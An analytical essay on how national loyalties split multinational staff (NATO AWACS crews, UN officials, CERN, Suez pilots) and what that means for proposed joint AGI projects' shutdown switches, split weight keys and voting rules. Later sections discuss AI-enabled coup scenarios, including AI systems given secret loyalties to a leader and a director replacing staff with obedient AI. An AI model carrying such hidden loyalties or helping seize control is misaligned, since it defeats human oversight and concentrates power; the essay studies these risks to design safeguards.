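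Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needed the Bundestag's approval before sending soldiers to fly in an aircraft that Germany did not own. The judges thought a later vote would be of little use in an integrated operation, because NATO's procedures, once under way, may lead to the use of force almost automatically, before parliament can react. They also considered advance approval less damaging to Germany's alliances than withdrawing soldiers later. In an emergency the government may send soldiers first and ask afterwards, but it must bring them back if the Bundestag demands it.

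The Libya war of 2011 showed that a government could withdraw its nationals from a mixed crew. Germany had abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force. On 23 March, SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011) reported that Germany was taking 60 to 70 soldiers off AWACS missions over the Mediterranean and returning four ships, with 550 personnel, to German command. The ships could leave as complete units, but the airmen had to leave crews in which they had trained with other nationalities. The withdrawal still went ahead, and the published accounts do not mention anyone refusing to go.

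Two days later the Bundestag voted by 407 to 113 to send 300 soldiers to fly in AWACS aircraft in Afghanistan, which freed other NATO crews for Libya. Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011) called the decision "a compromise of sorts". Germany had stayed out of the Afghan flights when they began earlier that year. The exchange limited the damage, but only because NATO happened to need AWACS crews in Afghanistan too.

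The fleet kept flying over Libya until the end of October. According to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011), it commanded and controlled all the alliance's aircraft there, including by giving live orders to fighters. The unit flew nearly 250 missions and more than 2,100 hours, according to DVIDS's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector*, an American military news item. It flew slightly more than one mission a day, averaging about eight and a half hours each.

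*2011 NATO E-3s during Operation Unified Protector*, by the aviation writer Visser (2018), describes how Britain, France and the United States sent their own radar aircraft to help NATO's. After working separately for the first week, they divided the day into eight-hour shifts, and the NATO crews mostly flew in the evening and at night. NATO's detachment in Sicily had two complete crews and a reserve. A Dutch officer told Visser that the operators were often so busy that the flight crew had to bring them coffee. Visser does not mention the German withdrawal, so the workload may have had other causes.

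The Bundestag commission later concluded that losing the German crews might not stop the AWACS fleet at once but would soon limit how long it could keep operating. Without them, the fleet could hardly carry out an operation planned for the medium term. It did fly over Libya for seven months without them, but three allies' aircraft flew alongside it and German crews relieved its people in Afghanistan. In a larger war, or if several governments had withdrawn at once, it would probably have run short of trained operators much sooner.

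A government may also leave a mixed unit to save money. Canada, the third-largest contributor to the AWACS programme, withdrew in 2014 and took home four complete flight crews. It expected to save 90 million Canadian dollars a year by leaving AWACS and a related surveillance programme. The Atlantic Council reported that without Canada's payments, NATO might have to take one of its 17 AWACS aircraft out of service.

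The constitutional ruling did not cause the German withdrawal over Libya. The Bundestag commission points out that the cabinet decided to stay out of the Libyan flights and, at first, the Afghan ones. The Bundestag cannot order a deployment that the government has not proposed, and it had approved all 138 government requests since 1994. The other allies still told Germany they were unsure its people would be there when NATO needed them, and its later help in Afghanistan did not fully reassure them.

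Germany did not withdraw everyone, either. In the Bundestag's *Erste Bilanz des Libyen-Krieges* (2011), a written answer to opposition questions, the government acknowledged that 119 German soldiers had served in the NATO headquarters that ran the Libya operation. It had not asked for the Bundestag's approval because these were permanent headquarters, where Germany fills posts without a separate mandate. Some of the soldiers had come from Germany as reinforcements. The government said that none of the 103 soldiers it had counted by early September had held a decision-making post.

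German officers therefore helped to run the air war from the ground, even though Germany took no part in the flying. Leaving them in place avoided disrupting the headquarters, and staff work attracts less attention than directing fighters from the air. Whatever the government's reasons, a country's staff in a joint body need not all leave together. Some may stay because their government finds them useful there or prefers not to raise the matter.

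### International officials and their governments

Soldiers on loan to NATO openly remain their governments' soldiers, whereas UN officials are supposed to be independent. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states must not try to influence them. Unlike soldiers in a national contingent, UN officials are employed and paid by the Secretariat, so on paper they have only one superior.

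The Soviet Union never accepted this idea of an independent official. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, argued that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Soviet citizens usually came to the Secretariat on secondment, a fixed-term loan from a government job, and Moscow required them to hand over part of their UN salaries. A seconded official knew that he would return to a Soviet post of his government's choosing, so Moscow could keep control of him without sending an order that anyone in New York might notice.

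Some officials broke with their governments. In 1978 Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet citizen in the UN Secretariat, refused an order to return to Moscow and stayed in the United States. But he had already been passing information to American intelligence, so he was hardly an independent UN official either.

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official at the UN whose superiors had praised his work, applied for American asylum in 1983. The UN barred him from its premises and did not renew his contract when it expired that December. It argued that he was on secondment and had no right to expect another term. The UN's administrative tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no grounds for overturning the tribunal's judgment.

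Democracies have put pressure on UN staff too. During the anti-communist investigations of the early 1950s, a US Senate subcommittee and a grand jury questioned Americans who worked for the UN. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who refused to answer, and in January 1953 President Harry Truman introduced loyalty checks on American staff. The tribunal later ruled in favour of some of the dismissed staff. The Secretariat is based in New York, so the government investigating its American staff was also the UN's host.

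After part of the Turkish army tried and failed to overthrow the government in July 2016, the government purged the armed forces, including many officers serving with NATO. That December, General Curtis Scaparrotti, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that Turkey had recalled or retired about 150 officers from NATO's command structure and that their loss had weakened his staff. The Bundestag commission had given a similar warning the year before about Germans, who hold some 15 per cent of the posts in that structure. It thought even a smaller loss could noticeably disrupt teams that had trained together.

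Turkey recalled its officers because the government suspected them, not because it disagreed with NATO over an operation. Their colleagues from other countries had little to do with it. Some of the officers went home and were arrested. Others asked for asylum in the countries where they were posted, and Norway granted it to several in 2017. A recall order is therefore less certain to work if the person expects prison at home and can legally stay where he is. But the officers who stayed abroad still lost their NATO posts, because those posts belonged to Turkey.

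CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a different kind of mixed staff. Most of the thousands of scientists who use its machines work for universities and institutes in their own countries, and they build and run experiments in large international teams. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new cooperation with Russian institutes. They let the main cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024. About a thousand people with ties to Russian institutes were using CERN when the war began, and several hundred of them still were when the agreement lapsed.

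For scientists at CERN, employer mattered more than nationality. Russian citizens who worked for CERN or for institutes in other countries could stay, and some found such jobs before the deadline. Those who still worked for Russian institutes lost their access. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation at Dubna, near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections. Others had to take over the departing teams' work on the experiments, but CERN's accelerators continued to run.

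Here the break came from the joint body's members, not from a recall by Moscow. The scientists had worked alongside Western colleagues for years, some for decades, and many of those colleagues regretted the decision. Governments outside the laboratory divided the teams, which had not split into national groups on their own. The governments could do this because each scientist's place depended on a contract with an institute in some country.

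### Taking over and leaving

Mixed units make it harder for one national group to act alone. Germans filled only about a third of the seats on an AWACS aircraft, so they would have needed accomplices to take the plane. The Bundestag commission applies similar reasoning to whole armed forces, arguing that countries which divide military tasks among themselves become unable to wage war on each other. No mixed unit described here faced an attempted seizure, so the protection is plausible but untested.

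A government can recall its citizens without their colleagues' cooperation. It can approach each citizen separately, and it may control their careers and pensions or be able to prosecute them when they return. It can also threaten relatives at home. Mixing nationalities makes a recall more damaging, because the remaining staff lose people they rely on and the government loses influence and goodwill. The prospect of this damage may discourage a government from acting over a minor dispute. It did not deter Germany in 2011, and the commission found no NATO or EU member willing to bind itself in international law to leave its people in place.

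Governments have the strongest hold over staff they have lent. Someone who works directly for an international body, has a permanent contract and can remain in the host state has much less to fear from a recall. The Turkish and Soviet cases suggest that all three conditions matter. Asylum protected some people from their governments, but they still lost their posts because those posts depended on their governments lending them. Staff who are citizens of the host state cannot escape their government's pressure by staying where they are, as the American loyalty investigations showed.

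Recalls also change the balance among the staff who remain. Suppose no country may supply more than 40 per cent of a team, and a country that supplies a third of it withdraws its people. A country that supplied 40 per cent of the original team would then make up 60 per cent of the remaining staff. A limit that prevents any country from holding a majority in normal times may therefore fail to do so in a crisis, unless the project replaces the missing people or stops work.

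On the Ricketts, the United States would not even have needed such a shift. It already had the ship, the captain and most of the crew. If the allied sailors had gone home, it could have replaced them with Americans. When the Germans left the AWACS crews, by contrast, several countries still shared the work and NATO still owned the aircraft. Germany was also the fleet's host state, but it let the planes leave for Sicily.

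## What proposals for a joint AGI project say about staff and governments

No joint AGI project appears to exist as of October 2026. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the detailed plans for a joint project come from researchers, not governments. If the members of such a project quarrelled, the outcome would depend largely on who employed the staff, whose law applied to them, where the computers were, who could stop the work and who could release the model weights. The plans differ on all five points, and they describe the computers in more detail than the staff.

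### Forethought's nine founders

Forethought's note of January 2026 contains the fullest plan, including a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought describes the note as a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. A small group of countries set up Intelsat quickly under temporary rules, and others joined later.

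The new project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out so that China can join more easily later. Members would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would give the project a near-monopoly.

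Governments would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had neither attacked a member nor trained very large models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could also buy shares but would have no vote.

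Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and whether to amend the treaty. However, the draft treaty mentions only the two thirds of votes. The omission is probably an oversight, since Forethought relies on the rule for major decisions to limit American power, but the smaller founders would have good reason to insist that the treaty also require the founders' agreement.

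The project would contract development to one or more companies rather than hire its own researchers. Forethought gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. All three are American or American-owned. A French or Korean engineer on the project would therefore probably work for an American employer, and anyone based in the United States would be subject to American law.

The draft treaty has no article on staff. It doesn't limit how many may come from one country. It also doesn't forbid staff to take instructions from their governments, although Article 100 of the UN Charter sets that rule for UN officials. Staffing is not among the major decisions, so the American majority could presumably set the rules on vetting and hiring. The treaty does provide for limits on the AI's loyalties, for example to stop it from being loyal to a single country or person.

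Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. Forethought's reasons are that the United States would be more willing to join and that electricity is generally cheaper there than in other likely founding countries. The other half would be in one or more of the other founding countries, so the treaty as worded would allow a single country to host all of it, leaving seven founders with none of the project's computers on their soil.

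### Guards against American defection

Forethought adds two safeguards to this arrangement. Each data centre would have a shutdown switch that the leaders of all the founding countries could use. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

Both safeguards are explicitly meant to guard against "defection by the US", such as an American takeover of the data centres. The plan therefore allows for a member state breaking away, and it identifies the US, which would have the most votes and the most computers, as the most likely to do so. It does not discuss how the staff would behave if that happened.

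The draft treaty says that nobody should be able to steal the models, even through a cyberattack by a state, but it does not mention switches or encryption. A government that signed it as written would have no legal right to shut down a data centre in another country.

Cryptographers can split a secret, such as the key to the encrypted weights, into nine parts so that any six will reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing. This would protect a stored copy of the weights well. But running or training a model requires using its weights, so the founders would have to decrypt them for everyday work. If the host state seized a data centre while the weights were decrypted, it might get a usable copy, unless the chips kept the weights hidden from whoever physically controlled the hardware.

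The switches have a different weakness. American troops or police who held a building could try to disconnect its switch before a foreign leader used it, so the other founders would have to notice the takeover early and act at once. Forethought's main text leaves unclear whether one leader could shut down every data centre or whether several would have to agree. If one leader were enough, the switches would protect better against a seizure, but any founder could also stop the project over a lesser dispute. The planners of the Multilateral Force left a similar question open.

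Forethought also expects governments to use their citizens as leverage. Its list of threats that could persuade the United States to accept a joint project includes governments banning their nationals from working on US-based AI projects. Chip-producing countries could also refuse to supply the United States, and some governments might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

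A ban of this kind would work much like Germany's withdrawal of its airmen from the AWACS crews. Forethought discusses threatening a ban as a way to bring the project about, but the draft treaty does not stop a government from making the same threat afterwards. Forethought also suggests that foreign researchers might become reluctant to help build AGI if the United States would end up completely dominant. If so, some might leave after an American takeover even if their governments did not tell them to.

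### Plans with other owners and hosts

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a partnership that leaves out the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources but not enough to compete alone. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The partners would pool their resources, including European public computing centres to which the EU has committed more than €20 billion.

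The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, on the view that researchers need to work together in large groups. It would use as little computing power as possible in non-member countries or under foreign ownership, since a foreign provider could cut off access or tamper with the models. Member governments would oversee the project, but its appointed leaders would run it without waiting for consensus on each decision.

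Leaving out the United States removes the member most able to take over, but the countries with the core facilities would still have an advantage over the rest. The blueprint has no rule for shutting the project down, and it leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The blueprint acknowledges that the partnership would still depend on American chips, so the United States could put pressure on it from outside.

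Abecassis and colleagues say more about recruiting staff than about the staff's legal position. They hope to "call home" leading researchers with high salaries and the chance to serve "their homelands" as well as humanity. In support, they report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have lived in California for decades, so it is weak evidence of how many would move. They also suggest that members could contribute talent instead of money. If members did this by lending government employees, those employees would have posts to return to at home, as the Soviet officials at the UN did.

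The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed open global investment, in which one or more companies develop AGI and people and governments around the world buy their shares. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20 per cent per country. In his main example, a single American company employs the staff and operates under American law. The American government could block a product, stop development until the company met safety standards, or insist on vetting technical staff to prevent espionage.

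Bostrom wants to make it hard for the host state, the United States, to take over the company. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Some data centres would be abroad if security allowed, and other governments could seize those on their territory as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. He also imagines a lock that would let a set number of parties, acting together, disable important hardware remotely.

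Bostrom argues that established property law is more dependable than new institutions designed for AGI, and that powerful investors would have a personal interest in defending it. This argument is reasonable for ordinary times, but a government that feared for its survival might well ignore shareholders, and Bostrom warns that very rapid AI progress would put any form of governance under great strain. He also doubts that an international project could keep its secrets if its staff came from nearly 200 countries. Strict vetting would reduce that problem, but it would probably exclude more foreigners than Americans and make the staff less international.

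The most detailed rules for stopping work come from a plan for a purely national project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, as a congressional commission urged in 2024. She takes no position on whether the government should do so and leaves the danger of concentrated power out of scope.

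Under her rules, any member of the technical staff who saw an imminent danger could ask a designated senior colleague to halt a training run, and that colleague would carry out the halt. The senior colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. A board of civilian experts would make the final decision, and a supermajority would have to approve a restart. The President could also order a halt.

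The table compares the four plans.

| Question | Forethought's nine founders | Partnership without the superpowers | Company open to global investment | US government project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | Companies under contract | Not settled; members may contribute talent | The company | The government and its contractors |
| Whose law binds them? | Not settled; probably that of the country where they work | Not settled | Mainly the host state's | American law |
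| Where are the computers? | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A few core facilities in member countries | The host state, with some abroad if security allows | Data centres cut off from outside networks |
| Who can stop the work? | Leaders of all founding countries | Not settled | The host government, and perhaps several parties acting together | Any technical employee at first, then the board; also the President |
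| Who can release the weights? | Two thirds of the votes and of the founders | The founders choose the method of release | The company, unless the host government objects | The board approves internal use |

No plan in the table protects staff from a recall by their own governments, and only the American project avoids the problem, because it answers to one government. Even for an American project, Hastings-Woodhouse expects foreigners to be easier to include outside the core project. She proposes a separate effort to develop ways of checking compliance with AI treaties, partly because it would need less strict security clearances and could cooperate with other countries.

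### Switches that need someone in the building

Tight security can make it harder for a foreign government to stop the work. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the data centres have no connection to outside networks. This rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the President would have to pass the order to a designated person inside the project. Forethought wants both very strong security and shutdown switches for nine countries' leaders. If its data centres were also cut off from outside networks, the Dutch prime minister could not shut them down directly from The Hague and would need someone in the American building to carry out the order.

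That person's nationality and employer would then matter a great deal. An American employee might refuse a Dutch order, particularly if the American government had just told the staff to ignore foreign instructions. A Dutch employee might be more willing to obey, but could do so only if the guards let him reach the controls. The project could allow a special link for the switch alone, which would weaken security somewhat, or station a small team from each founding country at every site.

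Giving every employee the power to halt a training run would solve part of this problem, but any government with a citizen on the technical staff could then tell that person to stop the work, giving it something like a brief red card. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that staff might use safety as a pretext for sabotage. To limit the damage, she proposes requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour, or alternatively allowing staff only to request a halt. In a joint project, the nationality of the senior people who decide could also cause disputes.

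### How many people a seizure needs

A military contingent can act only if many people cooperate, but a takeover of an AGI project might need very few. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could eventually use AI to seize power over a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace them.

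The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, for example by requiring military robots to obey the head of state. The head of an AI project could also give its systems a secret loyalty that tests do not detect. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military computers.

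In one of its fictional scenarios, the US government puts all advanced AI development under a single director. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into each new generation, including the systems the armed forces later deploy. By the time he orders robots to surround the White House, he needs no human accomplices. The scenario illustrates how these steps could fit together, but it is not evidence that they would work.

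The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as cyberattack and weapons development, and two of its three routes also require governments or armies to use such systems widely. Until then, a plotter would still need people to train the models, run the computers and guard the buildings. A mixed staff is therefore likely to offer the most protection in the project's early years and less as AI takes over the staff's work. If AI could also do the jobs of staff whose governments had recalled them, a recall would no longer halt the project.

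A coup can also succeed with a minority if everyone else stays passive. Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, explains this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a military coup mainly want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting each other. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to convince the army that they have already won. Davidson suggests that a tenth of an army could succeed this way, even if most of the rest privately supported the old government.

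He applies the same reasoning to AI. If 10 per cent of the systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could still win. Both figures are illustrative. By this reasoning, a group seizing a joint project might not need foreign colleagues to help, only to hesitate or wait for instructions from home. But taking over a research project differs from taking over a state, because the plotters would also have to keep the machines running and hold off other governments.

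Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a seizure of power would be easier if Western countries had only one project, though it gives no minimum number of plotters. With a single project, fewer outside experts could detect a secret loyalty, no Western competitor would have systems of similar strength, and the project would have closer ties to the US government. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" for these reasons, but it stresses that the overall effect is very uncertain.

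The project Forethought proposed in 2026 would also be centralised, because members would stop training advanced models elsewhere. Forethought still tentatively prefers it to a project controlled by the United States alone, but lists the concentration of power among its main doubts. The 2024 note raises the question of what would stop a central project from "ignoring the checks and balances" once it became very powerful. The switches and encryption in the 2026 proposal would partly address this by giving other governments some physical control as well as a legal right.

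*AGI and World Government* (2026), a companion note from Forethought, relies more on the other member governments. It argues that a project under several governments is less likely to become an autocracy, because if one turned authoritarian the others could oppose it. But it also argues that such a coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain, since it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. The remaining members would therefore be the most important check on a member that took over the project. They could withhold chips or manufacturing equipment, though this might come too late to affect computers already in use.

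These arguments concern governments, whereas the case for a mixed staff is that plotters would need accomplices from several countries. Forethought's report on coups recommends similar obstacles that do not involve nationality. These include dividing model development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and requiring more than one person's permission for access to models without safeguards. A digital fingerprint of the finished weights, stored in several safe places, would reveal later tampering.

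A joint project could add nationality to these rules by requiring the reviewers of each change to come from different countries and letting every founding government keep a copy of the fingerprint. A plotter would then need foreign help to make the change, or would have to remove the foreign reviewers first. Forethought also recommends that allied countries ideally help oversee any centralised project, and that different human teams remain in charge of different stages even after AI can do all the development work. Without human teams in charge, the project's leaders could replace the reviewers with AI systems, and a plotter would no longer need to persuade anyone from another country.

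## Whether the military evidence carries over to a joint AGI project

National contingents have often followed their own governments against a force commander, but there is no well-known case of a contingent taking over the whole force. If staff in a joint AGI project behaved the same way, a national split could prevent a seizure that needed help from foreign staff, but it would make it easier for a government to seize the project with help from its own nationals.

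If the other national groups leave the project, the result depends on whether the remaining group can run it alone. If it can, their departure removes the people most likely to stop it from taking over. Otherwise, it must win some of them back, and a takeover still requires collusion across borders.

### A takeover that needs five people

The probabilities here are illustrative assumptions. Suppose a seizure needs the cooperation of five people, who respectively run the computers, hold the keys to the weights, guard the building, control the shutdown switch and approve software changes. If each would join a plot with probability 0.1 and decides independently, all five join with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

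Now suppose all five are citizens of one country. Their government orders a seizure with probability 0.05, and each of them obeys such an order with probability 0.9. The chance that the order comes and all five obey is 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or about 3 per cent. This is roughly 3,000 times the earlier figure, because one decision by their government has replaced five separate decisions.

The chance of a seizure depends heavily on how obedient the five are assumed to be. If each obeyed with probability 0.5, it would fall to about 1 in 640. Researchers may well be less obedient than soldiers. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and suggests that an international one would attract them better, particularly if the president was unpopular in their field. On the other hand, the five might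 watch each other and all obey or all refuse. If they obeyed as a group with probability 0.9, the chance of a seizure would be 4.5 per cent.

Spreading the posts over several countries lowers the chance again. The table assumes that each foreigner, and each citizen who has received no order, joins with probability 0.1.

| Posts held by citizens of the country whose government may give the order | Chance that all five people join |
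|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 34 |
| 4 | 1 in 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first two foreigners each reduce the chance by a factor of about nine, and later ones reduce it by less. In practice, foreigners might be less willing to help another country's government than the table assumes, and one of them might raise the alarm. But foreigners from close allies would offer less protection. If the governments of all five people agreed to act together, the five posts would again depend on what amounts to a single order.

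### When the host state fills the empty posts

These figures apply only while the foreigners stay. Suppose citizens of the host state hold three of the posts and foreigners hold two, and the chance of a seizure is about 1 in 2,700. If both foreigners go home in a crisis and the host state gives their posts to its own citizens, the chance returns to about 3 per cent, assuming the replacements are as obedient as the three citizens who stayed.

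The host state may not find competent replacements. If it has an even chance of filling both posts, and needs two willing foreigners if it fails, the chance of a seizure is about 1.5 per cent. That is half the risk with certain replacement, but about 40 times the risk with the foreigners in place. If the host state could also dismiss its own citizens for refusing, and keep replacing them until it found willing ones, the staff would be no obstacle, and the chance would be 5 per cent, the assumed probability of the order.

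Egypt managed such a replacement at the Suez Canal. In July 1956 it nationalised the company that ran the canal, and 93 of the company's pilots walked out at midnight on a Friday that September. According to Time's *Nasser Reacts*, Egypt had 65 pilots left, and only 33 of them had experience on the canal. At 2:30 the next morning, a convoy of 13 ships left Port Said with Egyptian pilots.

The remaining pilots worked very hard. Time's *Under New Management* describes an Egyptian pilot who was on his third full-length trip in five days and called the work "really killing". He was also teaching one of 50 to 60 volunteers from several countries, so Egypt did not have to rely on its own citizens alone. Britain, France and other users had planned an association to run the canal, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Suez Crisis (1956–1957)*, Egypt's success in keeping traffic moving greatly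 weakened that plan.

The case shows that a host state with the physical asset can keep it running after losing most of its skilled foreign staff. This would probably be harder for an AGI project, because only a few people may understand a particular training run, whereas ships' officers from many countries could learn to pilot on the canal. Replacement staff could more easily learn to run a finished model than to train the next one, so a host state might keep the system it had but struggle to improve it. As AI systems take over more of the project's work, the loyalties of its staff will matter less.

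### Votes, keys and switches among nine founders

In Forethought's design, any six of the nine founders could decrypt the stored weights, so any four could block decryption. The United States would hold one of the nine parts, the same as every other founder. If it broke with all the others, they could still decrypt the stored copy, but it would need five of them to do so.

If the founders instead split between the five that already share intelligence, including the United States, and the other four, neither group could decrypt the stored copy of the weights. The five would be one short of the number needed, so the other four could block them. The copy would stay unusable until at least one founder changed sides.

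The votes favour the United States far more than the keys do. With 52 per cent, it could pass any ordinary decision alone and block anything the others proposed. The draft treaty also makes enforcing its own terms a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, so the other members' 48 per cent would not be enough to enforce the treaty against the United States.

For a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The other eight founders would have 15 between them, which is barely enough even if they all agreed. But the United States could also get the votes it needs from later members and countries in good standing, which could have up to 33 per cent. Under the draft treaty, the other eight founders could not block such a majority even if they all voted together. Any four of them could block it if the treaty included the rule from Forethought's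 main text that six founders must also agree.

The draft treaty also leaves open whether unsold shares and company shares count towards the total vote. Later members would buy the last 23 per cent of the shares in stages, and companies could own shares without voting. If neither kind counted, the United States would start with 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought gives the American share as 52 per cent of votes and clearly wants to limit American power over major decisions, so it is very unlikely to intend this result.

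The shutdown switches could give the smaller founders more power than their votes do, but it is unclear from the text whether one founder can use a switch alone. Suppose each of the nine leaders independently had a 2 per cent chance of deciding to shut the project down in a given crisis. If any one of them could do it, the project would stop about 17 per cent of the time. If three had to agree, it would stop about once in 1,600 crises. But during a seizure, three governments would have to agree to use the switch before the host state disconnected it.

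Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the project's chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. If those fractions matched the founders' shares, the United States would own about 78 per cent. The other founders could destroy only the remaining 22 per cent, which would punish an American takeover but not end it. Destroying chips is also permanent, so a government would probably hesitate to do it over a lesser dispute.

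### Three ways a split could end

After a split, a national group can continue alone if it has usable model weights, enough computing power and people able to run the system. If no group has all three, the work stops. If several do, they become rival projects, and if only one does, it controls the system. In most plans, the host state's group is best placed to continue alone.

A stoppage could follow if four founders withheld their parts of the key and no decrypted copy was in use, or if each side had something the other needed. This second kind of stoppage happened in the autumn of 2025 at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. After a Dutch government order led to Wingtech losing control of the firm, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees to take instructions only from their managers in China (Caixin, *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head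 Office*, 2025).

Nexperia's Chinese unit had an assembly plant but relied on the parent company for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Nexperia accused the unit of refusing to pay for them, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misusing company seals. At the end of October the parent stopped supplying the plant directly, though the plant had accounted for about half of Nexperia's volumes before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). Each side still controlled its own sites, but neither could easily do the other's work.

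A joint AGI project could break up in a similar way, except that both sides might have the finished model. Forethought's plan puts half the computing power outside the United States. If the model runs in both halves, each may have a decrypted copy when the project splits. Each side might also claim to be the lawful project, because the draft treaty makes the organisation itself the owner of the models. Both could then continue training from the same starting point, which would recreate the race the founders had hoped to end.

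Research on armies that split offers a partial parallel to a joint AGI project. *State breakdown and Army-Splinter Rebellions* (McLauchlin, 2023) examines rebellions that began when part of an army broke away instead of trying to seize the government at once. Inkstick Media's *Civil Workshopping* reports that these made up 11.2 per cent of his cases, compared with just over 13 per cent for coups. McLauchlin found them especially likely under rulers who had concentrated power in themselves, and concludes that an army well protected against coups can still fall apart. A joint project with many barriers to a takeover could also divide. But the causes he found, such as one-man rule and the loss of a superpower's support, have no close equivalent in a coalition of democracies.

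The United States would have the best chance of ending up in sole control. It would have half the project's chips on its soil and already has most of the world's AI computing power. If both sides began with the same weights, the Americans could probably train the next model faster, unless the chip-producing countries cut off supplies early enough. Rival projects might therefore eventually lead to control by the host state.

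If the chips kept the weights encrypted even from whoever held the building, the United States could seize its data centres and still be unable to use the model. The other eight founders could decrypt the stored copy and continue on their own half of the computers. This encryption is the most important protection in the design, but it is also one of the least certain, because Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible".

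### Whom people expect others to follow

A split also requires staff to choose a side, and each person's choice may depend on what they expect their colleagues to do. Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He rejects the older views that the stronger force wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

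Singh illustrates this with a simple game. Two officers prefer different sides, but both would rather back the same side than fight each other. Suppose an officer gets 2 points if both back the side he prefers, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they split. An officer who dislikes the plotters should join them if he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that his colleague will, while one who likes them needs only a chance above one third. The point values are only illustrative, but they show how an unpopular coup can succeed if everyone expects it to.

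His evidence includes statistics on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and detailed studies of seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Australian Outlook notes that Singh uses the term "making a fact" for convincing such officers that the plotters have already won. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's supporters persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters.

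Staff in a joint project could use nationality to predict whose orders their colleagues would follow. If Washington publicly ordered American staff to take over a data centre, each American would have some reason to expect the others to comply, since the same courts and employers could punish them all. A Dutch engineer could expect the other Dutch staff to look to The Hague. *How Dictatorships Work* finds that ethnic differences within a military make it more prone to factionalism. Ethnic factions usually compete for control of one state, though, while foreign staff have other countries to return to.

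A person can know what their compatriots will do without knowing who will win. In a joint project, staff would learn much of that from the guards, the police and the building's owner, all of whom would probably answer to the host state. Foreign staff would then have good reason to leave or wait. As Tom Davidson explained on AXRP, people who privately oppose a takeover may not dare to find out how many others agree with them. Nationality may therefore divide the staff without encouraging anyone to resist.

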